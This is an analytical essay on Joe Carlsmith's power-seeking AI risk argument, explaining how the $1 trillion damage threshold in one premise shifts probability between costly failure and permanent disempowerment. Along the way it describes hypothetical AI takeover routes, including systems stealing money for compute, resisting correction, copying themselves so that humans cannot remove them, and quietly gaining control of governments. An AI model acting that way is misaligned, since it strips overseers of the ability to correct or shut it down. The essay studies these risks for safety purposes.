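# How the damage threshold for "high-impact" AI power-seeking divides probability between two premises: costly failure and permanent human disempowerment

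## What are the two premises, and what separates them?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that advanced AI systems destroy humanity's long-term potential, either by killing everyone or by leaving people alive with no real control over their future. One of the main arguments for taking this risk seriously is that a capable AI system with the wrong goal has a reason to take resources from people and resist correction. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computing power and influence, and a system can't reach its goal if someone switches it off. Researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that very different goals lead to the same useful intermediate steps.

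In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, broke the argument for this risk into six premises and assigned a probability to each. Two of them differ in the scale of harm they describe. Premise 4, the high-impact premise, is that some AI systems will seek power in ways that cause very great harm, with the threshold set at more than $1 trillion of damage. Premise 5, the disempowerment premise, is that this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. AI systems could cause more than $1 trillion of damage without ever disempowering humanity, and the probability of each premise depends partly on where the damage threshold is set.

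### The argument and its numbers

All six premises concern what happens by 2070, and each assumes the earlier ones are true. They refer to "APS" systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware), which the next part explains. A credence is a degree of belief written as a probability. The last column of the table shows the running product of the credences.

| Premise | In plain words | Carlsmith's credence (2021) | All premises so far |
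|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | Building APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4 | Some deployed APS systems seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways | 65% | 13.5% |
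| 5 | Some of this power-seeking scales until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is the argument's well-known estimate of "about 5%". Carlsmith regarded it as a lower bound, because AI systems could also take power even if one of the premises is false, for instance if a system that falls short of the APS definition did so. He considered adding a percentage point or two for such cases, but admitted that the adjustment was unprincipled.

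Carlsmith soon raised his 5% estimate. In March 2022, he told a Harvard audience that his numbers had gone up, especially for premises 2 to 5, but that he had not settled on new ones (*Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*). In May 2022, he added a note to the report that put his total above 10%. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), he put the probability that AI destroys humanity's entire future in the double digits, though this claim is broader than the six premises and has no 2070 deadline. The 65% and 40% for premises 4 and 5 date from 2021, and Carlsmith has since come to think they are too low as a pair, but he hasn't said how much of the increase belongs to each.

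### APS systems and misaligned power-seeking

An APS system has three properties. It outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military or business strategy, hacking or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. That model is good enough to represent what gaining or keeping power over people would achieve. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans in this sense, but its model covers only the game, so it lacks the third property.

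Carlsmith deliberately set a low bar for capability because he preferred including some systems that might not be very threatening, even collectively, to excluding dangerous ones. This matters for premise 4 because an APS system can go badly wrong without being capable of a trillion dollars' worth of harm.

Suppose a bookkeeper keeps accounts better than anyone else the firm could hire, plans ahead, and understands what she could do with sole control of the bank account. If she adds up a column wrongly, she has failed at the job the owners gave her, whereas if she siphons off money, she is succeeding at something they didn't ask her to do. Carlsmith draws the same distinction between an employee who gives a bad presentation and one who steals. He reserves the word "misaligned" for the second kind of behaviour, which is unintended and caused by a problem with the system's objectives. By this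 definition, an AI system that loses money on the stock market because it misjudged a share price is incompetent rather than misaligned, since its objective was fine.

Misaligned behaviour becomes misaligned power-seeking when the system also tries to gain or keep power that its designers did not mean it to have. The bookkeeper would be doing this if she made herself the only person who could sign cheques, or arranged the files so that the owners did not dare dismiss her. Carlsmith illustrates the difference with an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. People in the other town may suffer badly, but Carlsmith regards the system as much less dangerous because it is not hacking into extra computers or fighting off the engineers who come to fix it.

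Cost alone therefore does not satisfy premise 4. A blackout that did $2 trillion of damage would not count if the AI system behind it had not tried to gain or keep power. The definition also covers power-seeking that hardly matters. In a footnote, Carlsmith credits the researcher Ben Garfinkel with the example of a robotic police officer that pins down the wrong person but otherwise follows instructions. The words "high-impact" are meant to exclude such cases.

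The bookkeeper example also illustrates conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing given that another has happened. Suppose that 100 firms employ such a bookkeeper, 20 of them lose a serious sum to her, and 5 of those 20 go bankrupt as a result. The probability of bankruptcy given a serious theft is 5 in 20, or 25%. The probability that a firm suffers both is 5 in 100, which is the 20% chance of a serious theft multiplied by that 25%. Premise 5's 40% is a conditional probability like the 25%. It is a share of the cases in which high-impact power-seeking has already happened, and it doesn't measure how common those cases are.

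### The wording

One premise in the list that opens Carlsmith's report is that some deployed APS systems will seek power in "unintended and high-impact" ways. His example of high impact is "collectively causing >$1 trillion dollars of damage", which a footnote specifies as 2021 dollars. Premise 5 is that some of "this power-seeking" will "scale (in aggregate)" until nearly everyone has lost power for good.

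The word "say" marks the trillion dollars as an illustration of "high-impact", so it is too strict to read premise 4 as the claim that damage will exceed exactly $1 trillion. Carlsmith keeps the word when he restates the premise in his closing section on probabilities, and in the abstract he gives premise 4 with no sum. He later cut the report to less than half its length for the volume *Essays on Longtermism*. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) takes the six premises from that shorter version in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, and he also has systems seeking power "in high-impact ways" with no dollar figure.

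In the 2022 talk, Carlsmith described the 65% as the chance of deployed systems failing in high-impact ways, "a trillion dollars of damage or more". His written reasons for the 65% and for the 40% both mention sums on that scale. The trillion-dollar figure does not define "high-impact", but he had it in mind when he chose these credences, so someone who applies them to a different amount of damage is no longer using his estimate.

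Apart from the sum, the premises differ in what they describe. Premise 4 is about harm, which could be over in a week, while premise 5 requires nearly all of humanity to lose power permanently. The phrase "this power-seeking" links them, because only behaviour that has already met the standard of premise 4 can scale up in premise 5. In the talk, Carlsmith called disempowerment "an extra step".

Thorstad, who thinks the overall argument fails, distinguishes between wanting some power and wanting all of it. Most people pursue money, but far fewer would rob a bank for it, and almost nobody seeks total and permanent control over humanity. So evidence that AI systems will want power, even if this does some harm to others, is not yet evidence that they will want so much that getting it would disempower everyone. Thorstad argues that premises 5 and 6 need this much stronger claim, and that the leading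 arguments do not establish it.

The words "in aggregate" in premise 5 weaken this objection somewhat. Carlsmith does not require any single system to aim at ruling the world, or to succeed at it. He points out that no single human rules over the chimpanzees, yet they are disempowered. Many systems that each want a moderate amount of power could leave people with very little. But Thorstad's objection still applies to permanence, because a defender of premise 5 has to explain why people could never reverse the combined effect of many moderate grabs for power.

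### Why 65%, and why 40%

The 65% on premise 4 assumes that people can build APS systems, have strong reasons to do so, and find misaligned systems much easier to make than aligned ones but still tempting to use. Carlsmith thought that in such a world the chance of a high-impact failure after deployment "goes up a lot". Because developers differ widely in caution, he expected the less responsible ones to start using risky systems and the others to feel pressure to follow or be left behind. He was also pessimistic about international coordination, which he compared to climate change, and doubted that companies would bear the full consequences of the risks they create, since the largest harms fall on the long-term future.

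The other 35% came mainly from three considerations. First, he expected a good number of warning shots before a failure this large, meaning cases where people see and correct misaligned power-seeking in comparatively weak systems, so premise 4 requires that people respond to them inadequately. Second, the systems might be limited in their abilities or in how far ahead they plan, which would limit the damage. Third, companies and governments have strong incentives to prevent a failure costing trillions of dollars. The last two are reasons to doubt that misaligned power-seeking will be that expensive, and are much weaker reasons to doubt that it will happen at all.

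The main reason to doubt premise 5 is the "very big difference" Carlsmith sees between a trillion dollars of damage, which he reckons at about six Hurricane Katrinas, and the complete disempowerment of humanity. He thinks it far from certain that power-seeking that causes the first will go on to cause the second, especially if AI capabilities climb slowly from moderate to very dangerous levels. In that case, he finds it plausible that people would face a series of worsening failures, such as AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure, and would contain each one. Bad incidents could also lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements.

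Carlsmith's estimate for premise 5 is as high as 40% because it applies only if AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. By then, the earlier safeguards have failed and the underlying technical problem is probably still unsolved. Things at that stage, in Carlsmith's words, "are looking dire". He thought the world might still respond effectively, but that this was far from certain. The same threshold also lowers his estimate, because a trillion dollars of damage is a long way short of losing everything.

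He did not want anyone to lean hard on these figures. When he put low and high estimates into all the premises, the total ran from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate wandered between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also named two biases that could affect any argument built like this one. People find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier premises are true, which for premise 5 means picturing life after an AI disaster of historic cost. And because people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, each extra premise tends to pull the product down. (He wrote a version with only three premises partly as a check on this.)

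Carlsmith did not think he had formulated premises 4 and 5 precisely enough for a prediction market. He invited others to try, but cautioned that very exact versions can accidentally exclude relevant scenarios. He also noted that two people who disagree about a premise may not have the same thing in mind. For example, one may take "high-impact" to mean a bad year for the banks, while the other thinks of a war. He considered the overall probability of permanent disempowerment by 2070 less ambiguous. That seems right, since two people can roughly agree on what it would mean for humanity to lose control for good without agreeing on how much damage counts as high-impact.

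Carlsmith used a round number, a trillion dollars, to make the vague term "high-impact" concrete. What would have changed if he had written $10 billion or $50 trillion instead?

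## What happens to each probability when the threshold moves?

Moving the threshold changes the two probabilities in opposite directions. A lower threshold of $10 billion raises the probability of premise 4 because more failures satisfy it. But many of those failures are fairly small, so a smaller share of all the failures that satisfy premise 4 would go on to disempower humanity, and the probability of premise 5 falls. A higher threshold of $50 trillion has the opposite effect. If AI systems can't disempower humanity without passing the threshold, the two changes cancel exactly and the probability of disempowerment stays the same.

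This follows from arithmetic, not from evidence about AI, and it depends on two conditions. Any AI takeover must at some point do at least that much damage, and the reader must use the same amount of damage for premises 4 and 5.

### Why the two changes cancel

All probabilities in this section assume that premises 1 to 3 are true. H is the event that misaligned power-seeking does more damage than the threshold, and D is the event that it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. Carlsmith put the probability of premise 4, P(H), at 65% and that of premise 5, P(D given H), at 40%.

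Disempowerment either comes with damage above the threshold or comes without it. Its probability is the sum of the two:

P(D) = P(D and H) + P(D and not H)

As in the bookkeeper example, the probability of both things happening is a product, so:

P(D) = P(H) × P(D given H) + P(D and not H)

This equation holds for any threshold. Now add the assumption that every D case is also an H case, meaning that nobody loses control of the future to AI systems without the damage passing the threshold. The last term is then zero, which leaves:

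P(D) = P(H) × P(D given H)

The left-hand side, the probability that people permanently lose power, depends on the AI systems and how people respond to them. Carlsmith could not have changed it by choosing a different dollar threshold for his fourth premise. So if a new threshold halves P(H), from 65% to 32.5%, it must also double P(D given H), from 40% to 80%, which keeps the product at 26%.

Carlsmith accepts the assumption, at least as a good approximation. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, thought that the report's six steps made the total probability too low. Carlsmith replied that he didn't think the premises missed many routes to catastrophe, partly because a trillion dollars of damage is "implied by basically any X-catastrophe [existential catastrophe] story".

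The probabilities of the other four premises don't change either. Premises 1 to 3 come earlier in the argument and don't mention an amount of damage. Premise 6, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, is conditional on both H and D. If D implies H, then H adds no information once D is given, and the probability stays at 95%. Under this assumption, Carlsmith's total of about 5% is the same for every threshold.

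### Three outcomes

It helps to picture 100 equally likely futures in which premises 1 to 3 are true. On Carlsmith's numbers, they divide as follows:

- In 35 futures, there is no high-impact failure. Misaligned power-seeking either doesn't happen or does less than $1 trillion of damage.
- In 39 futures, there is a recoverable catastrophe. AI systems do more than $1 trillion of damage by seeking power, but humanity does not permanently lose control.
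- In 26 futures, AI systems permanently disempower nearly all of humanity.

The 39 comes from subtracting the 26 futures that end in disempowerment from the 65 high-impact futures. In an appendix to his report, Carlsmith restates the premises as claims that things go well. He gives a 35% probability that there is no high-impact power-seeking, and a 60% probability that such power-seeking, if it occurs, does not grow into disempowerment. Taking 60% of the 65 high-impact futures also gives 39.

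These are shares of the futures in which premises 1 to 3 hold, and Carlsmith gave those premises a joint probability of 20.8%. Multiplying each share by that figure gives the unconditional probabilities: about 7% that the first three premises hold but no high-impact failure occurs, 8% for a recoverable catastrophe and 5.4% for disempowerment. The remaining 79% is the probability that at least one of the first three premises is false.

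The damage threshold separates the 35 futures from the 39. Suppose that in one future, AI systems take over several power companies and banks and do $3 trillion of damage before people regain control. That future counts as a recoverable catastrophe if the threshold is $1 trillion, but as one with no high-impact failure if the threshold is $10 trillion. Moving the threshold changes how the future is classified, but not how much damage was done or whether people recovered, so the number of futures in which people never recover is still 26.

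In some of the 35 futures below the threshold, no AI system seeks power that its designers didn't intend it to have. In others, AI systems steal a few billion dollars or keep some computers they should have given up. Lowering the threshold reclassifies the most damaging of these as high-impact failures, but Carlsmith didn't intend his 40% to apply to them.

### A worked example

The table varies the damage threshold while keeping the 26 disempowerment futures fixed. Only the $1 trillion row uses Carlsmith's numbers, and the other rows are illustrations.

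| Damage threshold | No high-impact failure | Recoverable catastrophe | Disempowerment | P(H), premise 4 | P(D given H), premise 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much lower | 10% | 64% | 26% | 90% | 29% |
| Over $1 trillion (Carlsmith) | 35% | 39% | 26% | 65% | 40% |
| Much higher | 60% | 14% | 26% | 40% | 65% |
| So high that only disempowerment passes it | 74% | 0% | 26% | 26% | 100% |

The other rows have no dollar figures because Carlsmith estimated P(H) at only one threshold, giving 65% at $1 trillion. To estimate it at $10 trillion, he would also have needed to estimate how many of the 39 recoverable catastrophes cost less than that. The equation can be used to calculate how premise 5's probability changes with P(H), but not how much P(H) changes with a particular dollar threshold.

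The probability of premise 5 should climb faster and faster as the threshold rises. Going from Carlsmith's row to the one above it brings 25 more futures over the threshold and lowers the probability by 11 percentage points, while going to the row below removes 25 futures and raises it by 25 points. The same 26 futures count toward premise 5 in all three rows, so removing others makes more difference when the total is smaller.

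P(H) can never drop below 26%, because all 26 disempowerment futures pass the threshold however high it goes. If the threshold is so high that only those futures pass, "high-impact" means "disempowering", and premise 5 is certain because it repeats premise 4. At the other extreme, a threshold of zero would count every instance of misaligned power-seeking as high-impact, including a robotic police officer pinning down the wrong person. Premise 5's probability would then be at its lowest, though still at least 26%.

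How much the threshold matters depends on how much probability goes to the middle group, recoverable catastrophes. Soares remarked that a trillion dollars isn't such a huge sum these days and offered to work with $10 trillion instead. But he gave both premises 95%, which leaves less than 5% for recoverable catastrophes, so even the highest possible threshold could not move either premise by more than about five points. Carlsmith gave recoverable catastrophes 39%, so raising the threshold could move his premises much further.

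Since the threshold has no effect on P(D), the argument can be made without it. The appendix to Carlsmith's report has a version with three premises, the last of which is that deployed misaligned systems disempower humans on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe. He gave this premise 20%, and the total again came to about 5%. The 20% is a little below the 25% that his original premises 4 to 6 imply, but the two aren't strictly comparable, because the shorter version doesn't assume strong incentives to build APS systems. Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed the report by filling in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, said he would rather skip premise 4 and estimate the probability of permanent disempowerment directly.

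A change of mind about the risk can alter the probability of disempowerment, which moving the threshold cannot do. Soares thought that only a narrow range of ability separates AI systems that can do a trillion dollars of damage from those that can kill everyone, and that the world might pass straight through it. Carlsmith replied that he had some sympathy with this and had been thinking about revising premise 5 to reflect a closer link between futures with a trillion dollars of damage and futures with full disempowerment. Suppose he had raised it from 40% to 60% and left premise 4 at 65%. The probability of disempowerment would have risen from 26% to 39%, and that of recoverable catastrophe would have fallen from 39% to 26%. If someone revises premise 5 but the product of the two premises stays the same, they may only have changed what they mean by "high-impact".

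### Disempowerment that never passes the threshold

The cancellation assumed that P(D and not H) is zero, but AI systems might gain lasting control without first doing a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith acknowledges this possibility in his replies to Garfinkel, where he imagines AI systems that outgrow human institutions without damaging anything. Multiplying the premises' probabilities leaves out such cases, because premise 5 covers only power-seeking that has already satisfied premise 4.

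The product P(H) × P(D given H) is lower than the true P(D) by P(D and not H). Suppose that, out of every 100 futures, 5 of the 35 with no high-impact failure still end in disempowerment. Then 31 futures in 100 end in disempowerment, but multiplying 65% by 40% gives only 26%.

Raising the threshold can't reduce the number of missed takeovers and may increase it, because a takeover that did too little damage to pass $1 trillion also did too little to pass $10 trillion. The next table continues the example, assuming that a lower threshold would catch 4 of the 5 missed futures and a higher one would miss 3 more.

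| Damage threshold | P(H) | P(D given H) | Product | Missed cases | True P(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much lower | 90% | 33% | 30% | 1% | 31% |
| Over $1 trillion | 65% | 40% | 26% | 5% | 31% |
| Much higher | 40% | 58% | 23% | 8% | 31% |

The true probability of disempowerment is still the same in every row. But someone who only multiplies would get a figure that falls from 30% to 23% as the threshold rises, and might conclude that the risk is smaller.

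Missed cases can also break the rule that a higher threshold makes premise 5 more likely. When every disempowerment future passes the threshold, raising it removes only recoverable futures, so the share that end in disempowerment rises. If some of the removed futures also end in disempowerment, the share rises only if that outcome is less common among them than in the original group, where it was 40%. Suppose a new threshold removes 15 futures, and 10 of them are takeovers that cost a few trillion dollars. That leaves 50 high-impact futures, 16 of which end in disempowerment, so premise 5 drops from 40% to 32%. This would require AI systems that do moderate damage to be more likely to gain permanent control than those that do enormous damage, which is odd but possible, since a system that is taking control quietly has little reason to cause more damage.

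Carlsmith's 95% for premise 6 would also cover only takeovers that had passed the damage threshold. A quiet takeover that fell below it could turn out better or worse for the long-term future than a violent one, so the 95% might not apply. Correcting the total probability of existential catastrophe would require adding the probability of the missed takeovers multiplied by their own chance of being catastrophic.

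Carlsmith seems to have thought that the argument misses few cases at this point. His report's examples of catastrophes outside the premises don't fit other parts of the argument. For instance, someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity when there was no strong incentive to. Unlike the case he described to Garfinkel, none is a takeover that did too little damage to meet the threshold. The 5 missed futures in the example would add about one percentage point to his overall 5%, after multiplying by the 20.8% for premises 1 to 3 and the 95% for premise 6. That is at least half of the point or two he considered adding for everything outside his premises.

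A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that defining "existential risk from misaligned AI" narrowly can move some cases into AI risk in general, which lowers the estimate for the narrower category without making anyone safer. The commenter thought this would mislead people less if the writer also estimated the broader risk. For premise 4, that would mean estimating P(D and not H) separately, or estimating P(D) directly and checking whether the product is lower.

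### Reading the two premises with different thresholds

The other way to get the wrong product is to use one meaning of H in P(H) and another in P(D given H). This can happen even without an unusual route to disempowerment.

Suppose a reader agrees with Carlsmith about all 100 futures but takes "high-impact" to mean a failure costing a few billion dollars. She gives premise 4 a probability of 90%, which is right for that threshold. She has no firm opinion about premise 5, so she borrows Carlsmith's 40%. Multiplying the two gives 36%, even though she believes that only 26 futures end in disempowerment. The extra 10 percentage points come from the 25 smaller failures that her threshold includes, because she has given each of them a 40% chance of growing into disempowerment when she believes that none of them does.

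Another reader also agrees with Carlsmith about every future but takes "high-impact" to mean something like a major war. He gives premise 4 a probability of 40%, borrows Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5, and multiplies them to get 16%. He has left out 10 disempowerment futures, because 65% of the futures that meet his threshold end in disempowerment, and he should have used that figure for premise 5.

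| How the reader combines the premises | Product | Total after all six premises |
|---|---|---|
| Low threshold for premise 4, Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5 | 36% | 7.1% |
| Carlsmith's threshold for both | 26% | 5.1% |
| High threshold for premise 4, Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5 | 16% | 3.2% |

The highest total is more than twice the lowest, even though the three people don't disagree about AI. A reader might also make the mistake in the other direction, keeping Carlsmith's 65% for premise 4 but imagining a much larger disaster at premise 5 and giving that 65% too. The product would be 42%. If they instead imagined a much smaller disaster and gave premise 5 29%, the product would be 19%.

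Writing the dollar figure into both premises only partly solves the problem. Garfinkel told Open Philanthropy that he found premises 4 and 5 somewhat hard to judge separately. When he tried to imagine an AI system causing $1 trillion in damage, he was very unsure whether to picture a financial crash, a pandemic, costly political unrest or a policy that slowed economic growth. He thought some of these would require a more frightening kind of misalignment than others. Releasing a virus, unlike lobbying for a wasteful policy, shows that an AI system will kill people to get what it wants.

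So even with the sum fixed at $1 trillion, a person could go wrong by picturing the wasteful policy when judging how likely premise 4 is and the virus when judging what would follow. H includes all of these cases, and P(D given H) is an average over them that gives more weight to the likelier kinds of disaster. It's much easier to think of one vivid disaster than to keep that average in mind, and the disaster that comes to mind may change from one premise to the next.

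Carlsmith warned that two people might understand a premise differently, but added that a single person working out their own view can stick to one interpretation. That is enough for the cancellation to work. Two people can use different thresholds and still reach the same P(D), provided each keeps to one threshold throughout. But nobody can safely combine one person's probability for premise 4 with another's for premise 5 without checking that both used the same threshold.

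A forecaster can look for the mistake by estimating P(D) directly and comparing it with the product. When superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) later reviewed the argument, their survey included a question calling for this kind of comparison for existential catastrophe. The question, which Carlsmith reproduces in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, was meant to detect the bias that can come from multiplying the probabilities of many steps, but it would also reveal a shifted threshold. In the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Garfinkel wrote that his answers had implied a total of 0.4%, when he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. A gap like that is a sign that some of the estimates are inconsistent with each other, though it can't show which ones.

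Forecasters would be safer starting with the three outcomes. If they divide 100 futures into no high-impact failure, recoverable catastrophe and disempowerment, they choose the threshold only once and can calculate the probabilities for both premises from the same split. A split of 35, 39 and 26 gives 65% for premise 4 and 26 out of 65, or 40%, for premise 5.

### Why one premise's probability says little by itself

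Two forecasters can agree about every future in the worked example and still give premise 5 probabilities of 29% and 65%, if the first has the "much lower" threshold in mind and the second the "much higher" one. The gap between their numbers therefore doesn't have to mean that they disagree about whether humanity could recover from an AI disaster. If two forecasters both give premise 5 a probability of 40%, but one puts P(H) at 90% and the other at 40%, the first thinks disempowerment has a 36% chance and the second 16%.

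Premise 4 has the same weakness. "A 90% chance of a high-impact failure" sounds much more alarming than "a 26% chance", yet both describe the same beliefs in the worked example. The number is useful when its threshold is stated, since a government or an insurer might want to know the chance of an AI failure costing over $1 trillion, whatever happens afterwards. Without the threshold, it only gives an upper limit on P(D). If every disempowerment future passes the threshold, P(D) can't be higher than either P(H) or P(D given H). So someone who hears only Carlsmith's 65%, or only his 40%, can conclude that he puts disempowerment at or below that figure, but not that he puts it at 26%.

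People can easily leave out the dollar figure when they repeat these probabilities. In the main text of *Superforecasting the premises*, Carlsmith compares his probabilities with the superforecasters' under the labels "High-Impact Failures" and "Disempowerment", and he mentions the trillion dollars only in a footnote. The earlier reviewers' survey included the sum in the question itself, and Carlsmith says the superforecasters' version was very similar. Respondents therefore probably saw the figure, though readers of the main text may not.

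Thorstad's restatement leaves out the sum and turns each premise into a plain claim about the future, whereas Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on those before it. Thorstad's disempowerment premise is then just the claim that D will happen, so its probability doesn't depend on the threshold. On Carlsmith's numbers, that probability would be 5.4%, or 26% for someone who already accepts premises 1 to 3. The 26% already includes the 65% for premise 4, so multiplying the two would count the chance of a high-impact failure twice and wrongly give 17%.

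## What exactly do the two thresholds measure?

The lower threshold is a sum of money, so placing a future among the 65 high-impact ones means adding up the cost of the damage. The upper threshold is a loss of power. To place a future among the 26 that end in disempowerment, someone has to judge who controls the world and whether people could ever take that control back, and the cost of the damage doesn't settle either question.

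Disempowerment doesn't correspond to any dollar amount of damage, although the word "scale" in premise 5 suggests that it lies further along the same measure as a trillion dollars. A war might destroy half the world's wealth and leave people in charge of what remained. AI systems might also quietly gain control of every government without damaging any property. So there may be no damage threshold so high that only disempowerment would pass it, even though the arithmetic allows for one.

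Another difference is that damage only accumulates, while AI systems can gain power and later lose it. Rebuilding a flooded city does not subtract from the damage the flood did. Carlsmith uses "power" to mean, roughly, whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective, including money, computers, weapons and influence. A single event can count toward both measures, as when an AI system steals a large sum and keeps it. But a burst dam counts only as damage, and a rigged election might count only as a shift in power.

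He draws a related contrast between AI and nuclear accidents. Contamination from a reactor is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, whereas a power-seeking system would be working against the people who wanted to stop it. A meltdown and a rogue AI system might cost the same, so the dollar figure alone doesn't measure this active opposition, which worries him most.

### How much is a trillion dollars?

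In a footnote, Carlsmith gives rough damage figures for three disasters as a comparison. He took the Hurricane Katrina figure from Wikipedia and the Covid-19 figure from the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers.

| Disaster | Cost | Compared with the $1 trillion threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Katrina | about $160 billion | about a sixth |
| Chernobyl nuclear accident | about $770 billion | about three-quarters |
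| Covid-19, United States only | about $16 trillion | sixteen times |

If an AI system had caused Chernobyl by seeking power, the damage would have fallen a little short of the threshold, and premise 4 would still have been false. Covid-19 did sixteen times the threshold amount of damage in one country. It killed a great many people, but human institutions continued to run the world. So an event can far exceed the lower threshold without coming close to the upper one.

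The pandemic also shows how uncertain such totals are. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares put its cost at $10 trillion in a passing remark, without specifying which countries or harms he meant. His figure differs from the one in the table by six times the threshold. The difference doesn't matter for a disaster as large as Covid-19, since both figures are far above $1 trillion. But for one the size of Chernobyl, the method of counting could decide whether premise 4 is true.

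One such choice is whether to assign a dollar value to deaths, which Carlsmith doesn't specify. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure American regulators use in cost-benefit analyses of safety rules, 100,000 deaths come to $1 trillion. Without that value, a system that killed 100,000 people with a pathogen would add only hospital bills and lost work to the total, which might fall well short of the threshold. The better reading includes deaths, because a measure of disaster that ignored them would be very odd.

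### Adding up the damage

A more generous rule for adding up damage works like a lower threshold, so two forecasters who both write "$1 trillion" could in effect be using very different thresholds.

Premise 4 counts the damage that AI systems do "collectively", so a thousand unrelated systems that each do $1 billion of damage meet the trillion-dollar threshold just as one system that does it all would. Carlsmith repeats the point in his closing section, where he describes failures on the scale of trillions of dollars "in combination". He counts damage this way because he thinks many uncoordinated systems could together cause a catastrophe that nobody could trace to a single release, even though each decision to deploy might add only a little risk and each system might be able to do only limited harm. Counting only the largest incident would leave out such catastrophes.

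The disadvantage is that a thousand separate billion-dollar frauds and one trillion-dollar attack are very different warnings about the future. A company might deal with each fraud in a few weeks. If more of the 65 high-impact futures consist of small frauds, the estimate for premise 5 should be lower.

Carlsmith doesn't say over what period to add up the damage, except that everything in the argument happens by 2070. Taken literally, this makes the threshold quite low. If APS systems arrived in 2030, they would need to do only $25 billion of damage a year to reach $1 trillion by 2070, which is about one Hurricane Katrina every six years. The world economy produces something like $100 trillion a year, so an annual loss of that size might seem more like a routine expense than a disaster.

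He seems to have pictured more concentrated damage. He expected companies and governments to have incentives to prevent such failures. Those incentives would be strong if a disaster cost $1 trillion in a year, but weak if the losses were spread over four decades and thousands of firms, since no single firm or government would lose enough to feel much pressure. His comparison with hurricanes also suggests concentrated damage. The 65% therefore fits best with damage that falls within a few years, or in a series of incidents that people at the time would recognise as one problem. A forecaster who adds up all the damage until 2070 should probably go higher than 65% on premise 4 and lower than 40% on premise 5.

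The $1 trillion threshold is set in 2021 dollars, which adjusts it for inflation but not for economic growth. If prices rise 2% a year, a failure in 2050 would have to cost about $1.8 trillion in 2050 dollars to meet it. If the world economy grows by 3% a year after inflation, it will be a little over four times as large in 2070 as in 2021, and the threshold will have fallen from about 1% of a year's output to about a quarter of 1%.

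Advanced AI might make growth much faster, and premises 1 and 2 assume a world in which people can build such systems and have strong reasons to. If growth runs at 3% until 2050 and 10% after that, the economy in 2070 will be about sixteen times its 2021 size. A $1 trillion loss would then be about the same share of the economy as a $63 billion loss in 2021, which is less than half the damage from Katrina. Setting the threshold at 1% of world output would avoid this, but Carlsmith chose a fixed sum, and anyone using his numbers should keep to it while remembering that it gets easier to reach as the economy grows.

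People might have to do a lot of damage themselves to stop a misaligned system. Carlsmith imagines one that has made so many backup copies of itself that humans can't remove them all without some drastic "reset", such as shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. The system might not have stolen or broken anything by then. But if a shutdown reduced world output by a tenth, the loss would be about $27 billion a day and would pass $1 trillion in just over five weeks.

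People would ordinarily say the system caused that loss, because nobody would have turned off the internet otherwise. Estimates of a nuclear accident's cost normally include evacuation and clean-up, and it would be strange to treat AI differently. But the cost of a response depends partly on how frightened or cautious people are, so a nervous government could make premise 4 true by overreacting to a minor incident. Counting response costs also tends to add futures in which humans still had enough control to carry out a shutdown.

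A sensible limit is to count the direct cost of containing the system but not the benefits people give up afterwards. Carlsmith thinks that nuclear accidents led countries like the United States to cut back on nuclear power, and that this was plausibly harmful on balance. If a frightening incident led to a worldwide ban on some kinds of AI, the lost growth might be worth many trillions of dollars. If such losses counted, almost any incident that led to strict regulation would be high-impact, even one in which the system had done no harm.

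If an AI system steals $1 trillion, the victims lose the money, but the world has as many houses and factories as before. An economist might call this a transfer and record little or no damage. In his answers to Open Philanthropy, Garfinkel lists things that "$1 trillion in damage" might mean, including the destruction of physical infrastructure and the collapse of a very valuable company. The collapse raises the same difficulty as the theft. If a company worth $1 trillion dissolves, its shareholders lose their investment, but its buildings still stand and its staff can find other work.

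For this argument, stolen money should count in full. Theft is one of the most obvious ways a system could gain power, so a measure that counted it as zero would miss what premise 4 is about. For a similar reason, the measure should not subtract the good that AI systems do. A system that earns its owners $5 trillion and steals $1 trillion has still taken $1 trillion, even though it has left them richer overall.

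Damage counts only if it results from problems with the systems' objectives. If a criminal gang orders an AI system to empty bank accounts and it obeys, the system is doing what its users want, and the fault is theirs. Carlsmith leaves scenarios in which AI systems give power to the wrong people out of his total. But if a company suspects that its system will seek power and deploys it anyway for profit, he still classes the behaviour as unintended, although he concedes that this isn't a very principled choice.

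Real incidents could easily mix the two. Suppose the gang's system steals $1.2 trillion, gives the gang $800 billion as ordered, and secretly keeps $400 billion to buy computers for itself. Only the $400 billion comes from misaligned behavior, so the theft would fall short of the threshold despite its size. Investigators might also be unable to tell how much of the plan was the gang's idea.

Carlsmith says he has no rigorous way to trace behaviour to a system's objectives, and he doubts that the distinction will always be deep or easy to draw. He suggests that, if necessary, people could stop talking about alignment and look at unintended behaviour, or at catastrophic behaviour whatever its source. That would make the damage much easier to add up, but it would also include damage from misuse and accidents, which would raise the probability of premise 4 without adding much to the probability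 that AI systems take over.

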